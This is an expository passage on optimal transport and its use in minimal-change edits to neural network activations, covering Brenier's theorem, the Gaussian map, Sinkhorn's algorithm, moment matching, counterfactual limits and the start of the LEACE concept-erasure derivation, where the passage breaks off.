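# Optimal transport and minimal-change edits to neural network representations

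## The optimal transport problem and its solvable cases

Optimal transport is the mathematical study of how to turn one distribution of mass into another at the least total cost of movement. It began in 1781 with a memoir by the French mathematician Gaspard Monge, who asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich gave the problem its modern form in 1942. In the late 1980s, Yann Brenier worked out the form of the best solution when the cost is squared distance. Machine learning researchers widely adopted the theory after 2013, when Marco Cuturi showed that a simple algorithm could compute good approximations quickly.

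Researchers have since applied optimal transport to the numbers inside neural networks. Changing those numbers can stop a language model from producing insults or remove a classifier's access to a person's gender. Ideally, such an edit would change nothing else. Optimal transport formalizes part of this goal as finding the edit that reaches a chosen target distribution while moving the numbers as little as possible.

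### Representations as clouds of points

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The list that a layer computes for one input is the input's representation, or activation, at that layer. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and in a modern language model d is often in the thousands.

Steering means changing these representations while the model runs to change its output, without changing its weights. For example, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, treat reducing toxic language as a transport problem. They run a set of toxic sentences and a set of non-toxic sentences through a model and record the activations at each layer. A language model computes a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so they average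 over the tokens to get one point per sentence. The toxic points are a sample from the source distribution, and the non-toxic points are a sample from the target distribution. From these samples they fit a function that moves source points towards the target, and they apply it to new activations as the model generates text.

The problem concerns distributions rather than individual sentences because a toxic sentence has no designated non-toxic counterpart. The data show where toxic and non-toxic sentences lie as groups, but not which point should go where. Geneticists face the same difficulty when they follow cells over time, since sequencing a cell destroys it and they can't measure it again. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) gives this missing pairing as a standard reason for using the theory, which supplies a pairing with the least total cost.

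The simplest steering method adds the difference in means, the vector from the source mean to the target mean, to every activation. This shifts the whole cloud of activations without changing its shape. If the target cloud is wider, narrower or oriented differently, the moved points will not match the target distribution, and some may land in regions where the model's later layers received few activations in training. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this is a source of unwanted behaviour. The argument is plausible, but it combines two separate requirements, that the points should land in the right distribution and that they should move no further than necessary. Many maps meet the first requirement, and the distance they move the points is used to choose among them.

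### Monge's maps and Kantorovich's couplings

Write P_s for the source distribution and P_t for the target. A transport map is a function T such that, if x follows P_s, then T(x) follows P_t. Monge's problem, with squared distance as the cost, is to

minimise E‖x − T(x)‖² over all transport maps T from P_s to P_t,

where E is the average over the source. (Monge himself counted plain distance. Squaring makes long moves dearer, so that one move of length 2 costs as much as four moves of length 1, and it also makes the problem far more tractable.)

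A transport map may not exist. In the smallest example, from Chewi and colleagues, all the source mass sits at 0, while half the target mass sits at −1 and half at 1. A function sends 0 to a single point, so it cannot cover both. The same problem arises with ordinary data. A map from 400 equally weighted toxic sentences to 500 non-toxic ones can reach at most 400 of the 500 targets, so it misses at least 100.

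Kantorovich's remedy was to let mass split. He replaced the map by a coupling, a joint distribution γ of pairs (x, y) whose first coordinate follows P_s and whose second follows P_t. His problem is to

minimise E‖x − y‖² over all couplings γ of P_s and P_t.

In the example at 0, the coupling that sends half the mass each way solves the problem at a cost of 1.

Unlike Monge's problem, this one always has a solution, provided both distributions have finite average squared length. At least one coupling always exists, because x and y can be drawn independently. The set of couplings is also compact, so any sequence of couplings whose costs approach the lowest possible value has a subsequence that converges to a coupling. The cost of that limit cannot exceed the limit of the costs in the sequence, so it attains the minimum. For finite samples, a coupling is a table of non-negative numbers P_ij,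 the mass that goes from source point i to target point j, with prescribed row and column totals. The cost is linear in the table, and *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) treats the problem as a linear program, a type of problem for which reliable solvers have existed since the 1940s. It also shows that when the two samples have the same number of equally weighted points, some optimal coupling is a one-to-one pairing, so splitting mass does not lower the minimum cost and Monge's problem has the same minimum.

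The square root of the smallest cost is the Wasserstein distance:

W2(P_s, P_t) = ( min over γ of E‖x − y‖² )^(1/2).

The Wasserstein distance is a true distance between distributions because it is symmetric, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and obeys the triangle inequality. It also reflects how far apart the distributions are. Two point masses at x and y have a Wasserstein distance of exactly ‖x − y‖, whereas total variation, another common measure, gives the same value for any two distinct points, however close they are.

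The choice of cost function is an assumption about the network. Euclidean distance counts a unit of movement the same in every direction, but a small change in one direction may alter the network's output sharply while a large change in another has little or no effect. A minimal edit under W2 is minimal in distance, but experiments are needed to determine whether it also minimizes side effects.

### One dimension: pair the sorted values

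On the real line, the optimal solution matches source and target values in sorted order, the smallest to the smallest, the second to the second and so on. For two source values x1 < x2 and two target values y1 < y2, crossing the pairs (x1 to y2, x2 to y1) increases the summed squared distance by 2(x2 − x1)(y2 − y1) compared with keeping them in order. This increase is positive, so uncrossing any crossed pair reduces the total, and when no crossed pairs remain, the values are matched in sorted order.

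If the source is {0, 2, 4} and the target is {3, 4, 8}, all with equal weights, sorted pairing sends 0 to 3, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8. The squared distances are 9, 4 and 16, with an average of 29/3, about 9.67. Reversed pairing sends 0 to 8, 2 to 4 and 4 to 3, with squared distances 64, 4 and 1 and an average of 23. Both edits produce exactly the set {3, 4, 8}, so the distribution after the edit can't be used to tell them apart, even though the second reverses the order of the points and more than doubles the average squared distance.

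Most of the 9.67 comes from the means. Peyré and Cuturi give the identity

W2² = ‖μs − μt‖² + W2² between the two distributions after centring each at zero,

where μs and μt are the source and target means. Here the means are 2 and 5, so the first term is 9 and only 2/3 remains for the change of shape. Adding the difference in means, 3, to every source value gives {3, 5, 7} at a cost of 9, which is close to the target but does not match it.

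For distributions in general the rule reads

T = Q_target ∘ F_source.

F_source(x) is the share of the source at or below x, and Q_target(r), the quantile function, is the value at which the target reaches the share r. In the example, two thirds of the source lies at or below 2, and the target reaches two thirds at 4, so 2 goes to 4. When the source has a density, T is an exact transport map and the best one for every cost that is a strictly convex function of the displacement. In one dimension, squaring the distance therefore gives the same best map as cubing it.

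### Brenier's theorem

In many dimensions there is no order to sort by. Brenier's theorem says what takes its place. Suppose that both distributions have finite average squared length and that the source has a density, which means that its mass is spread through the space and not heaped on single points or thin sheets. Then Kantorovich's problem has exactly one solution, that solution never splits a point's mass, and it takes the form

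T(x) = ∇φ(x), with φ a convex function.

A convex function is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Its gradient ∇φ(x) is the vector of its slopes at x. In one dimension, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the sorting rule is a special case of the theorem.

The proof rests on the same idea as uncrossing. Expanding the square gives

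E‖x − y‖² = E‖x‖² + E‖y‖² − 2E⟨x, y⟩.

The source alone determines the first term and the target alone determines the second, so the optimal coupling maximizes the average inner product ⟨x, y⟩. Cyclically exchanging destinations among source points cannot lower its total cost. By a theorem of Rockafellar, any set of pairs (x, y) with this property has a convex function for which each y is a slope at its paired x. The coupling could split mass only at kinks, where the function has several slopes. Kinks occupy no volume, so a source with a density puts no mass on them, and almost every source point has a single destination.

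The converse also holds, as Chewi and colleagues prove: any transport map that is the gradient of a convex function is optimal. We can therefore show that a map is optimal by checking that it reaches the target and is such a gradient, without comparing it with other maps. This is easy to check for a linear map x ↦ Ax, which is the gradient of a convex function exactly when the matrix A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Such a matrix can stretch and squeeze space along perpendicular axes but cannot rotate it.

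The density condition is an idealisation for real networks. Some layers output exact zeros for many inputs, which puts positive probability on sets of zero volume, and the empirical distribution of a finite sample has no density.

### The Gaussian map

The most useful case in many dimensions is the one where both distributions are Gaussian. Let the source have mean μs and covariance matrix Σs, and the target mean μt and covariance matrix Σt. A covariance matrix records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The optimal map is

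T(x) = A(x − μs) + μt, with A = Σs^(-1/2) (Σs^(1/2) Σt Σs^(1/2))^(1/2) Σs^(-1/2).

Here Σs^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σs, and Σs^(-1/2) is its inverse. Read from right to left, T first subtracts the source mean, which centers the cloud at the origin. The right-hand Σs^(-1/2) then whitens the cloud, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The middle factor stretches the whitened cloud until its covariance is Σs^(1/2) Σt Σs^(1/2), which the left-hand Σs^(-1/2) then turns into Σt. Finally, T adds μt to move the cloud to the target's mean.

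A simpler way to match the covariance is to whiten the data and then multiply by Σt^(1/2). Any rotation can be inserted between the two steps, because whitened data has identity covariance and rotation leaves that unchanged. All these maps reach the target, but only A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so by the test above it is the optimal one.

For example, suppose both means are zero, the source has variances 1 and 4 along two uncorrelated axes, and the target has variances 4 and 1 along the same axes. Then A doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, moving points an average squared distance of 2. Rotating the source by 90 degrees reaches the same target, but the average squared distance is 10.

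The minimal cost also has a closed form, in which tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

W2² = ‖μs − μt‖² + tr( Σs + Σt − 2(Σs^(1/2) Σt Σs^(1/2))^(1/2) ).

If the covariances are equal, the second term vanishes, A is the identity, and the map only adds μt − μs. Steering by the difference in means is therefore optimal transport between Gaussians with equal covariances. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations, σt/σs. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, apply the same formula to images, which are far from Gaussian, and note that it still produces the target's mean and covariance at the least transport cost.

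### Going part of the way

A full transport may be more than one wants. Given an optimal map T, the partial map

T_λ(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

moves each point a fraction λ of the way along a straight line to its destination. At λ = 0 nothing happens and at λ = 1 the transport is complete. With λ = 1/2 the set {0, 2, 4} becomes {1.5, 3, 6}. Rodríguez and colleagues, who use λ as the strength of their intervention, credit the idea to a paper of 1997 by Robert McCann.

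Every displacement shrinks by the factor λ, so the transport cost falls to λ² times the full cost. In the example, moving the points halfway reduces the cost from 9.67 to about 2.42. The partial map is also optimal for the distribution it produces, because a weighted average of x and the gradient of a convex function is itself the gradient of a convex function. The intermediate distributions therefore lie on a shortest path, and the one at λ is at a Wasserstein distance of exactly λ times W2 from the source. Replacing a share λ of the source points with target points gives a different result. With half the points replaced, the blend has points all the way from 0 to 8, while transport gives a single cloud halfway between the source and the target.

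Rodríguez and colleagues present the bounded scale as an advantage over methods that add a multiple λ of some vector, where λ has no natural upper limit. If the vector is the difference in means, though, the two formulas are identical, and transport's contribution is to identify λ = 1 as the point where the source mean reaches the target mean. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that behaviour changes in proportion to λ, so moving half the distance in activation space may not halve the toxicity.

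### Entropic transport and Sinkhorn's algorithm

For general samples one has to solve the linear program, which becomes slow when the samples are large. Entropic optimal transport changes the problem slightly so that a much simpler method will do. Let the source points have weights a_i and the target points weights b_j, and let C_ij be the squared distance between source point i and target point j. The entropic problem is to

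minimise Σ C_ij P_ij + ε Σ P_ij (log P_ij − 1)

over all couplings P. The second term rewards couplings that spread their mass over many pairs, and the number ε > 0 sets how strongly. Setting the derivative to zero, with one multiplier for each row total and each column total, shows that the solution must have the form P_ij = u_i K_ij v_j, where K_ij = exp(−C_ij/ε). All that remains is to find the positive numbers u_i and v_j that make the totals come out right. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them as follows.

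1. Compute the table of squared distances C_ij.
2. Compute K_ij = exp(−C_ij/ε), which is close to 1 for near pairs and close to 0 for distant ones.
3. Set every v_j to 1.
4. Set u_i = a_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j. All row totals are now correct, but the column totals are usually wrong.
5. Set v_j = b_j / Σ_i K_ij u_i. This corrects the column totals and disturbs the rows, generally by less than before.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until both sets of totals are right to the accuracy wanted, and then form P_ij = u_i K_ij v_j.

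Each pass needs only multiplications of a matrix by a vector, which graphics processors do very fast.

Regularization blurs the solution. Peyré and Cuturi show that as ε shrinks to zero the solution approaches an optimal coupling, and that as ε grows it approaches the independent coupling, in which every source point sends mass to all targets in proportion to their weights. However, Schioppa (2019), in *Learning to Transport with Neural Networks*, reports that values of ε too close to zero cause rounding errors and slow convergence, and uses no value below 0.005.

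Steering requires a map, so a coupling must also be converted into one. For squared distance, the usual method sends each source point to the average of its destinations. The table gives the results for the source {0, 2, 4} and the target {3, 4, 8}.

| ε | Average squared distance under the coupling | Average destinations of 0, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 9.67 | 3, 4, 8 |
| 1 | 9.83 | 3.12, 3.88, 8.00 |
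| 8 | 11.95 | 3.56, 4.59, 6.85 |
| very large | 16.33 | 5, 5, 5 |

The destinations have the correct mean, 5, in every row, but their spread shrinks as ε grows, until all three points collapse onto the target mean. A user who picks a large ε for speed and then averages will get a cloud with the right mean but too little spread.

### Why a few hundred samples are not enough

The formulas so far assume that the distributions are known. In practice we have only samples, and in steering there are few of them, on the order of hundreds according to Rodríguez and colleagues. Pairing the sampled points determines where those points should go. The difficulty is deciding where to move a new activation that falls between them, which the pairing does not determine.

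Chewi and colleagues bound how far a sample of n points is, on average, from the distribution that produced it. They use W1, the version of the Wasserstein distance that counts plain distance. For distributions on the unit cube in d ≥ 3 dimensions the bound is a constant times

√d · n^(-1/d).

Halving the bound requires 2^d times as many samples, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. With 500 samples in 2,000 dimensions, the factor n^(-1/d) is about 0.997. The bound is then barely smaller than √d, the length of the cube's diagonal, so it guarantees almost nothing.

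A simple count shows that the task can be hard, which an upper bound alone does not prove. Cutting each axis of the cube in half produces 2^d boxes, and 500 samples can fall in at most 500 of them. If the mass is spread evenly, nearly all of it lies in boxes with no samples. Activations are probably not spread so evenly. If they lie close to a low-dimensional surface, estimation should be easier than in the worst case, though how much easier is unclear for any given layer.

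Researchers therefore usually fit a map from a small family instead of the general one. In 2,000 dimensions, a translation has 2,000 parameters, and a separate affine map for each neuron has 4,000 in total. The full Gaussian map needs two covariance matrices with about two million distinct entries each. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 samples has zero variance in at least 1,501 of the 2,000 directions, so it has no inverse, and Σs^(-1/2) does not exist without regularisation. Belrose and colleagues apply such a correction even though they have more images than dimensions. Researchers can estimate a restricted map, but it can generally match the target only in the statistics that its few parameters control.

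## How matching moments relates to matching whole distributions

Whoever fits a map with few parameters therefore has to decide which features of the target distribution it should match. Work on neural representations mostly uses one of three requirements. In each case the problem is to

minimise E‖x − T(x)‖² over maps T of the source,

and the requirements differ in what they demand of the moved points T(x):

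- Mean matching: T(x) has the target's mean μt.
- Covariance matching: T(x) has the target's mean μt and its covariance Σt.
- Full matching: T(x) follows the target distribution P_t.

A map that matches the whole distribution also matches the covariance, and a map that matches the covariance also matches the mean. The minimum transport cost therefore stays the same or rises as the requirement gets stricter. For mean matching and covariance matching, this minimum has an exact formula that holds for almost any source distribution and takes a few lines to prove.

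### The cheapest way to match the mean

Write D = T(x) − x for the displacement of a point. All maps that match the mean have the same average displacement, μt − μs. Squared length is a convex function, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Hence

E‖D‖² ≥ ‖E D‖² = ‖μt − μs‖².

The gap between the two sides is E‖D − E D‖², the variance of the displacement, which is zero only if every point moves by the same vector. Adding the difference in means is therefore the only mean-matching map that minimizes the mean squared displacement. Sending every source point to μt also matches the mean, for example, but its mean squared displacement is larger by tr Σs, the total variance of the source.

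Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Representation Surgery* that the shift is optimal among affine maps. The argument from Jensen's inequality also covers nonlinear maps and assumes nothing about the shape of either distribution, so steering by the difference in means does not require Gaussian activations. The further claim that the shifted points follow the target distribution does require an assumption about shape.

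### The cheapest way to match the covariance

Any map that matches the target's mean and covariance satisfies

E‖x − T(x)‖² ≥ ‖μs − μt‖² + tr( Σs + Σt − 2(Σs^(1/2) Σt Σs^(1/2))^(1/2) ).

The right-hand side is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with these means and covariances. The inequality, named after Matthias Gelbrich, holds even if neither distribution is Gaussian.

To prove it, centre both sets of points by writing u = x − μs and v = T(x) − μt. Expanding the square gives

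E‖x − T(x)‖² = ‖μs − μt‖² + tr Σs + tr Σt − 2E⟨u, v⟩.

The requirement fixes every term except the last, so the cheapest map is the one with the largest average inner product E⟨u, v⟩. To find a ceiling on it, take any symmetric matrix S with positive eigenvalues. A squared length is never negative, so

0 ≤ ‖S^(1/2)u − S^(-1/2)v‖² = ⟨u, Su⟩ − 2⟨u, v⟩ + ⟨v, S^(-1)v⟩.

Averaging over the source turns this into

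2E⟨u, v⟩ ≤ tr(SΣs) + tr(S^(-1)Σt).

Each choice of S gives a ceiling that holds for all the maps at once. Now choose S = A, the matrix of the Gaussian map. Because AΣsA = Σt, both traces equal tr(AΣs), which is also the trace of

K = (Σs^(1/2) Σt Σs^(1/2))^(1/2).

So E⟨u, v⟩ is at most tr K, and substituting this into the expanded square gives the bound. (If Σt is singular, then A has no inverse. Using A plus a small multiple of the identity, and letting the multiple shrink to zero, leads to the same result.)

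The Gaussian map T(x) = A(x − μs) + μt attains the bound. Whatever the shape of the source distribution, the moved points have mean μt and covariance AΣsA = Σt. Since v = Au, the squared length in the proof is zero at every point. When both covariances have full rank, any other map that produces the same mean and covariance makes that squared length positive for some points, so its transport cost is higher.

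Two pairs of statisticians reached this result separately in the same year. Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982), in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, showed that the largest inner product equals the lowest ceiling. They added a note in proof that a paper on the same problem had just appeared, which was Dowson and Landau (1982), *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*. Dowson and Landau's formula contains (ΣsΣt)^(1/2) in place of K, but the two matrices have the same eigenvalues and therefore the same trace, as Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023) verify in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors*. Knott and Smith (1984), in *On the optimal mapping of distributions*, studied full matching and gave a sufficient condition for a joint distribution to be optimal. Gelbrich (1990) proved that the formula gives the exact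 Wasserstein distance for a wider family than the Gaussians.

The Gaussian map needs a source that varies in every direction. Suppose the source lies on a line in the plane, with x1 a standard Gaussian and x2 = 0, and the target has mean zero and identity covariance. An affine map sends a line to a line or a point, so it can't produce this covariance. The curved map (x1, 0) ↦ (x1, (x1² − 1)/√2) matches both the mean and the covariance at a transport cost of 1, which equals the lower bound. The same problem arises when the source covariance is estimated from fewer samples than dimensions, because the estimate is singular.

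### When two moments are enough

Full matching can cost more than covariance matching, and the excess has a formula. Ansari and Rüschendorf (2026), in *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*, show that for any coupling of a source point x with a target point y,

E‖x − y‖² = (the Gelbrich bound) + E⟨z_s − z_t, K(z_s − z_t)⟩.

Here z_s = Σs^(-1/2)(x − μs) is the whitened source point, and z_t = K^(-1)Σs^(1/2)(y − μt) is the target point, whitened and rotated to align its axes with the source's. The identity is stated for elliptical distributions, whose density is constant along concentric ellipsoids, but the algebra uses only the means and covariances, so the identity holds for any two distributions with full-rank covariances.

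The last term is zero only if z_s = z_t for every pair, that is, y = A(x − μs) + μt. Covariance matching and full matching therefore have the same transport cost exactly when the Gaussian map carries the source onto the target. The target must then be a copy of the source, shifted and stretched along perpendicular axes. Any two Gaussians meet this condition. So do any two members of Gelbrich's wider family, which consists of elliptical distributions whose density falls off from the centre by the same law, such as uniform distributions on ellipsoids. A source of any shape also meets it if the target is that source shifted, or with each coordinate rescaled by a positive factor.

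Otherwise the excess can be large. Ansari and Rüschendorf calculate it between a Gaussian and a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is elliptical but produces extreme values far more often. If the two have the same mean and covariance, matching covariances requires no movement, and K is the common covariance matrix. In one of their 100-dimensional settings, K has two distinct eigenvalues and trace 10,000, and the excess is about 3,300. Full matching therefore requires an average squared movement of about a third of the total variance. If the variance is spread much more unevenly over the directions, the excess falls to between 2,098 and 2,281. Heavy tails are a difficult case. Hamm and Korzeniowski compared planar distributions with rotated copies of themselves, and in many of their examples the Gelbrich bound was a good estimate of the true distance even though no map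 attained it.

### The three requirements on one small example

In one dimension the Gelbrich bound simplifies to (μs − μt)² + (σs − σt)². The source {0, 2, 4} and target {3, 4, 8} from the previous section have means 2 and 5 and standard deviations √(8/3) ≈ 1.63 and √(14/3) ≈ 2.16. The means contribute 9 to the bound and the standard deviations contribute 0.28, for a total of 9.28. The least cost of full matching is the average squared difference between corresponding quantiles of the two distributions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics credits this formula to Salvemini for discrete distributions and to Dall'Aglio in general.

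| Requirement | Where 0, 2 and 4 go | Transport cost | Squared Wasserstein distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | 3, 5, 7 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Covariance matching | 2.35, 5, 7.65 | 9.28 | 0.51 |
| Full matching | 3, 4, 8 | 9.67 | 0 |

Matching the variance removes only about a quarter of the squared distance that remains after matching the mean, because the two sets differ mainly in skewness. The target has two low values and one high one, while the source is symmetric about its mean. An affine map keeps a symmetric set symmetric, so matching the mean and variance cannot reproduce the target's skew.

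Stricter requirements do not always bring the moved points closer to the target, although they do in the example above. Suppose instead that the source has half its mass at −1 and half at 1, while the target has 98% of its mass at 0 and 1% at each of −10 and 10. Both means are 0, so mean matching moves nothing, and the squared Wasserstein distance to the target is 2.60. The variances are 1 and 2, so covariance matching moves the source points out to −1.41 and 1.41, which raises the squared distance to 3.43. The target's variance comes entirely from its few remote points, but the affine map matches it by moving all the source points away from 0, where nearly all of the target lies. Outliers among activations could produce the same effect, which is a reason to measure the distance to the target before and after covariance matching.

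### Why matching alone does not determine a map

In the previous section, the Gaussian map and a quarter turn both took a source with variances 1 and 4 to a target with variances 4 and 1, at transport costs of 2 and 10 respectively. The Gaussian map's cost is 2 because, according to *On the Bures-Wasserstein Distance Between Positive Definite Matrices* (2017), the covariance part of the cost reduces for diagonal covariances to a Hellinger distance, which squares and adds the differences between the standard deviations.

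These two maps belong to a continuous family. Whiten the source, rotate it by an angle θ, and then stretch it to the target's covariance. Every angle gives a map that matches. The average inner product between a point and its image is 4 cos θ, so the cost is

5 + 5 − 2 · 4 cos θ = 10 − 8 cos θ.

The Gaussian map is the case θ = 0, and the quarter turn is the case θ = 90 degrees. At 180 degrees the cost reaches 18. This is the maximum for any covariance-matching map here, because Dowson and Landau also proved an upper bound, in which the minus sign before 2K becomes a plus.

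If the source is Gaussian, every map in the family also matches the whole distribution, because an affine image of a Gaussian is Gaussian and is determined by its mean and covariance. Requiring a full match therefore doesn't narrow the choice of map. Brenier's theorem does, and it selects the Gaussian map because the matrix for θ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues only at θ = 0.

### Matching without minimising movement

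Researchers often match distributions without solving a transport problem. One common tool is the maximum mean discrepancy, which begins with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two points. It compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution and y and y′ are independent draws from the other.

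The kernel determines which differences between the distributions the discrepancy can detect. With k(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩, the formula reduces to ‖μs − μt‖², which is zero exactly when the means are equal. With k(x, y) = (1 + ⟨x, y⟩)², the discrepancy is zero exactly when the means and covariances are equal. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), where h is a chosen width, it is zero exactly when the distributions are identical.

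The discrepancy has a practical advantage over the Wasserstein distance. For a bounded kernel, its estimation error with n samples shrinks like 1/√n in any number of dimensions, whereas the previous section's bound for the Wasserstein distance shrinks like n^(-1/d). But the discrepancy barely changes with distance once two distributions are far apart. For two point masses 5h apart, the squared discrepancy under the Gaussian kernel is about 1.99999, and at 10h it is 2.00000 to five decimal places, although the Wasserstein distance has doubled. A map trained to reduce the discrepancy would get almost no guidance at that range.

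Adversarial training replaces the fixed kernel with a second network, the discriminator. It proceeds in alternating steps:

1. Apply the current map T to a batch of source points.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these moved points from a batch of target points.
3. Change T so that the discriminator makes more errors.
4. Repeat until the discriminator does no better than guessing.

If the discriminator could represent any function and training always found the best one, it would fail to beat guessing only when the two distributions were identical. A weaker discriminator can fail while the distributions still differ. For example, a linear discriminator with logistic loss cannot achieve a lower loss than guessing once the means are equal, so a map trained against it only needs to match the mean.

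Both methods evaluate the set of moved points and ignore which source point each one came from. The sorted and reversed pairings from the previous section therefore have the same maximum mean discrepancy and give any discriminator the same task. Training may end at a map that moves points only a little, particularly if it starts from the identity, but the objective does not require this. If training can move both groups, it can also make the two distributions identical by sending every representation to zero, which, as Singh and colleagues point out about concept erasure, discards all other information in the representations.

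An obvious remedy is to add the cost of movement to the objective and minimise

(discrepancy) + α E‖x − T(x)‖²

for some α > 0. The result is then a compromise between matching and staying put. With the kernel ⟨x, y⟩, the best map adds the difference in means multiplied by 1/(1 + α), so α = 0.1 leaves the source mean about 9% short of the target mean. Optimal transport treats matching as a constraint instead, and so has no such weight to choose. For large α the combined objective keeps the points near their original positions, which may be preferable when the estimate of the target is poor.

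### What a nonlinear predictor can still detect

Equal group means are enough for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of an attribute does better than a constant guess under a convex loss, such as the logistic loss. Matching the covariances as well extends this guarantee to quadratic predictors. The coordinates of a representation and all their pairwise products form a longer representation, whose mean is the same for both groups when the original means and covariances match. The result for linear predictors then applies to the longer representation, so no predictor whose score is a quadratic function of the original coordinates does better than a constant guess.

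Other nonlinear predictors may still succeed. For example, suppose one group has half its mass at −1 and half at 1, while the other has half its mass at 0 and a quarter at each of −√2 and √2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, yet checking whether |x| equals 1 identifies the group without error. The Gaussian and Student distributions in 100 dimensions are a less contrived example. After whitening, more than 99% of the Gaussian points lie at a distance between 8 and 12 from the centre, while about two thirds of the Student points lie closer than 8, so a predictor that used only the length of the vector would often be right.

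This matters because the layers after an edit are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues found that image classifiers rely largely on means and covariances early in training and become sensitive to higher-order statistics later. A fully trained network may therefore respond to differences that remain after covariance matching. Matching the full distributions would remove every difference between the groups at the edited layer, but with thousands of dimensions, a few hundred samples are too few to verify that a map has done so.

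### Why the cheapest pairing need not be the counterfactual

Optimal transport does not establish that T(x) is a counterfactual, the representation that the network would have computed for the same input if only the attribute had been different. The data consist of two separate samples, and every map that carries the source onto the target fits them equally well. Choosing the map that moves the representations least is a convention, and we can't tell from the data whether it is right.

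For example, suppose the source is Gaussian with variances 1 and 4, and changing the attribute rotates each representation by a quarter turn. The true counterpart of the point (1, 2) is then (−2, 1). The target has variances 4 and 1, so optimal transport instead doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, sending (1, 2) to (2, 1). The average squared error of its predictions over the source is 10, whereas predicting the target mean for every point would give an error of 5. The optimal transport map therefore predicts individual counterparts less accurately than a constant does, even though it reproduces the target distribution exactly and moves the points as little as possible.

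The optimal map gives the true counterfactuals under some conditions. If changing the attribute adds the same vector to every representation, or stretches the representations along perpendicular axes, then the true change is the gradient of a convex function. By Brenier's theorem, only one such map carries a source distribution with a density to a given target, so optimal transport recovers it. A weaker guarantee holds whatever form the change takes. If the true change moves points by an average squared distance c, the optimal map moves them by an average squared distance of at most c, and by the triangle inequality the average squared error between the two is at most 4c. The error is therefore small when the attribute has little effect on the representation, but because the bound is four times the size of the effect, it does not guarantee that the optimal map moves points in the right direction.

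Matching also removes differences between the two samples that have nothing to do with the attribute. For example, suppose 80% of the men in a set of biographies are engineers and 20% are nurses, and the proportions are reversed for the women. If one coordinate of the representation is 0 for engineers and 1 for nurses, full matching has to move 60% of the men from 0 to 1, and mean matching shifts every man by 0.6. Neither change is justified, because the counterfactual biography of a male engineer describes a female engineer, for whom the coordinate is still 0. Matching more of the target distribution can't fix this, since the unwanted difference is part of the target. Users can instead balance the samples by profession before fitting the map, or match the groups separately within each profession.

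Singh and colleagues call their covariance-matching method Minimally Modified Counterfactuals. The Gelbrich bound supports "minimally modified" if the modification must match the mean and covariance. Justifying "counterfactuals" also requires evidence from paired inputs that differ only in the attribute, such as a biography written once with "he" and once with "she". An experimenter could apply the map to the activation for the first version and measure how far the result is from the network's activation for the second.

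## Erasing a concept by equalising class means (LEACE)

Concept erasure is a weaker requirement than producing a counterfactual, because the edited representation only has to prevent predictors from recovering the attribute. For linear predictors, the smallest affine edit that does this has an exact formula. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derived it and named the method least-squares concept erasure.

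### Linear guardedness and equal means

Let x be a representation and z its class label, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. A linear predictor computes one score per class, Vx + b, and a loss function penalises wrong scores. The representation linearly guards the label if, for every non-negative loss that is convex in the scores, no choice of V and b has a lower average loss than the best constant scores. The previous section stated that equal class means are sufficient for this, and *LEACE* proves that they are also necessary.

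Suppose every class mean equals the overall mean μ. The average score within each class is then Vμ + b. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that average score. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant predictor that outputs Vμ + b for every input.

For the converse, a single loss is enough. Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities and charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Its derivative with respect to the score of class i is q_i − z_i, where q_i is the predicted probability of the class, and z_i is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. If a constant guess is optimal, the derivatives with respect to b and V must vanish at V = 0, so

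E[q_i − z_i] = 0 and E[(q_i − z_i)x] = 0.

Since q_i is constant here, the left-hand equation gives q_i = p_i, the share of the data in class i. The right-hand equation then becomes p_i μ = p_i μ_i, where μ_i is the mean of class i, so μ_i = μ.

The covariance between the representation and the label expresses the same condition, because

Cov(x, z_i) = E[x z_i] − p_i μ = p_i(μ_i − μ),

which is zero for every class exactly when the means are equal.

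Guardedness limits a linear classifier's loss but not its accuracy, because the error rate is not a convex function of the scores. Suppose every point in one class is at 0, while 90% of the other class is at 1 and 10% is at −9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression can only return a constant. But if the classes are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the points correctly.

### Whiten, project, undo the whitening

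An affine edit r(x) = Bx + c changes the covariance with the label from Σxz to BΣxz, where Σxz is the matrix with columns p_i(μ_i − μ). It erases the label exactly when B sends all these columns to zero. Many matrices do this, including B = 0. LEACE is the edit of this kind with the smallest E‖r(x) − x‖². Let Σ be the covariance matrix of all the representations, pooled across classes. The edit then takes four steps:

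1. Subtract μ from x and multiply by Σ^(-1/2), which whitens the data.
2. Project the whitened point orthogonally onto the span of the columns of Σ^(-1/2)Σxz, the whitened directions that covary with the label. Call this projection Π.
3. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) to undo the whitening.
4. Subtract the result from x.

In one line,

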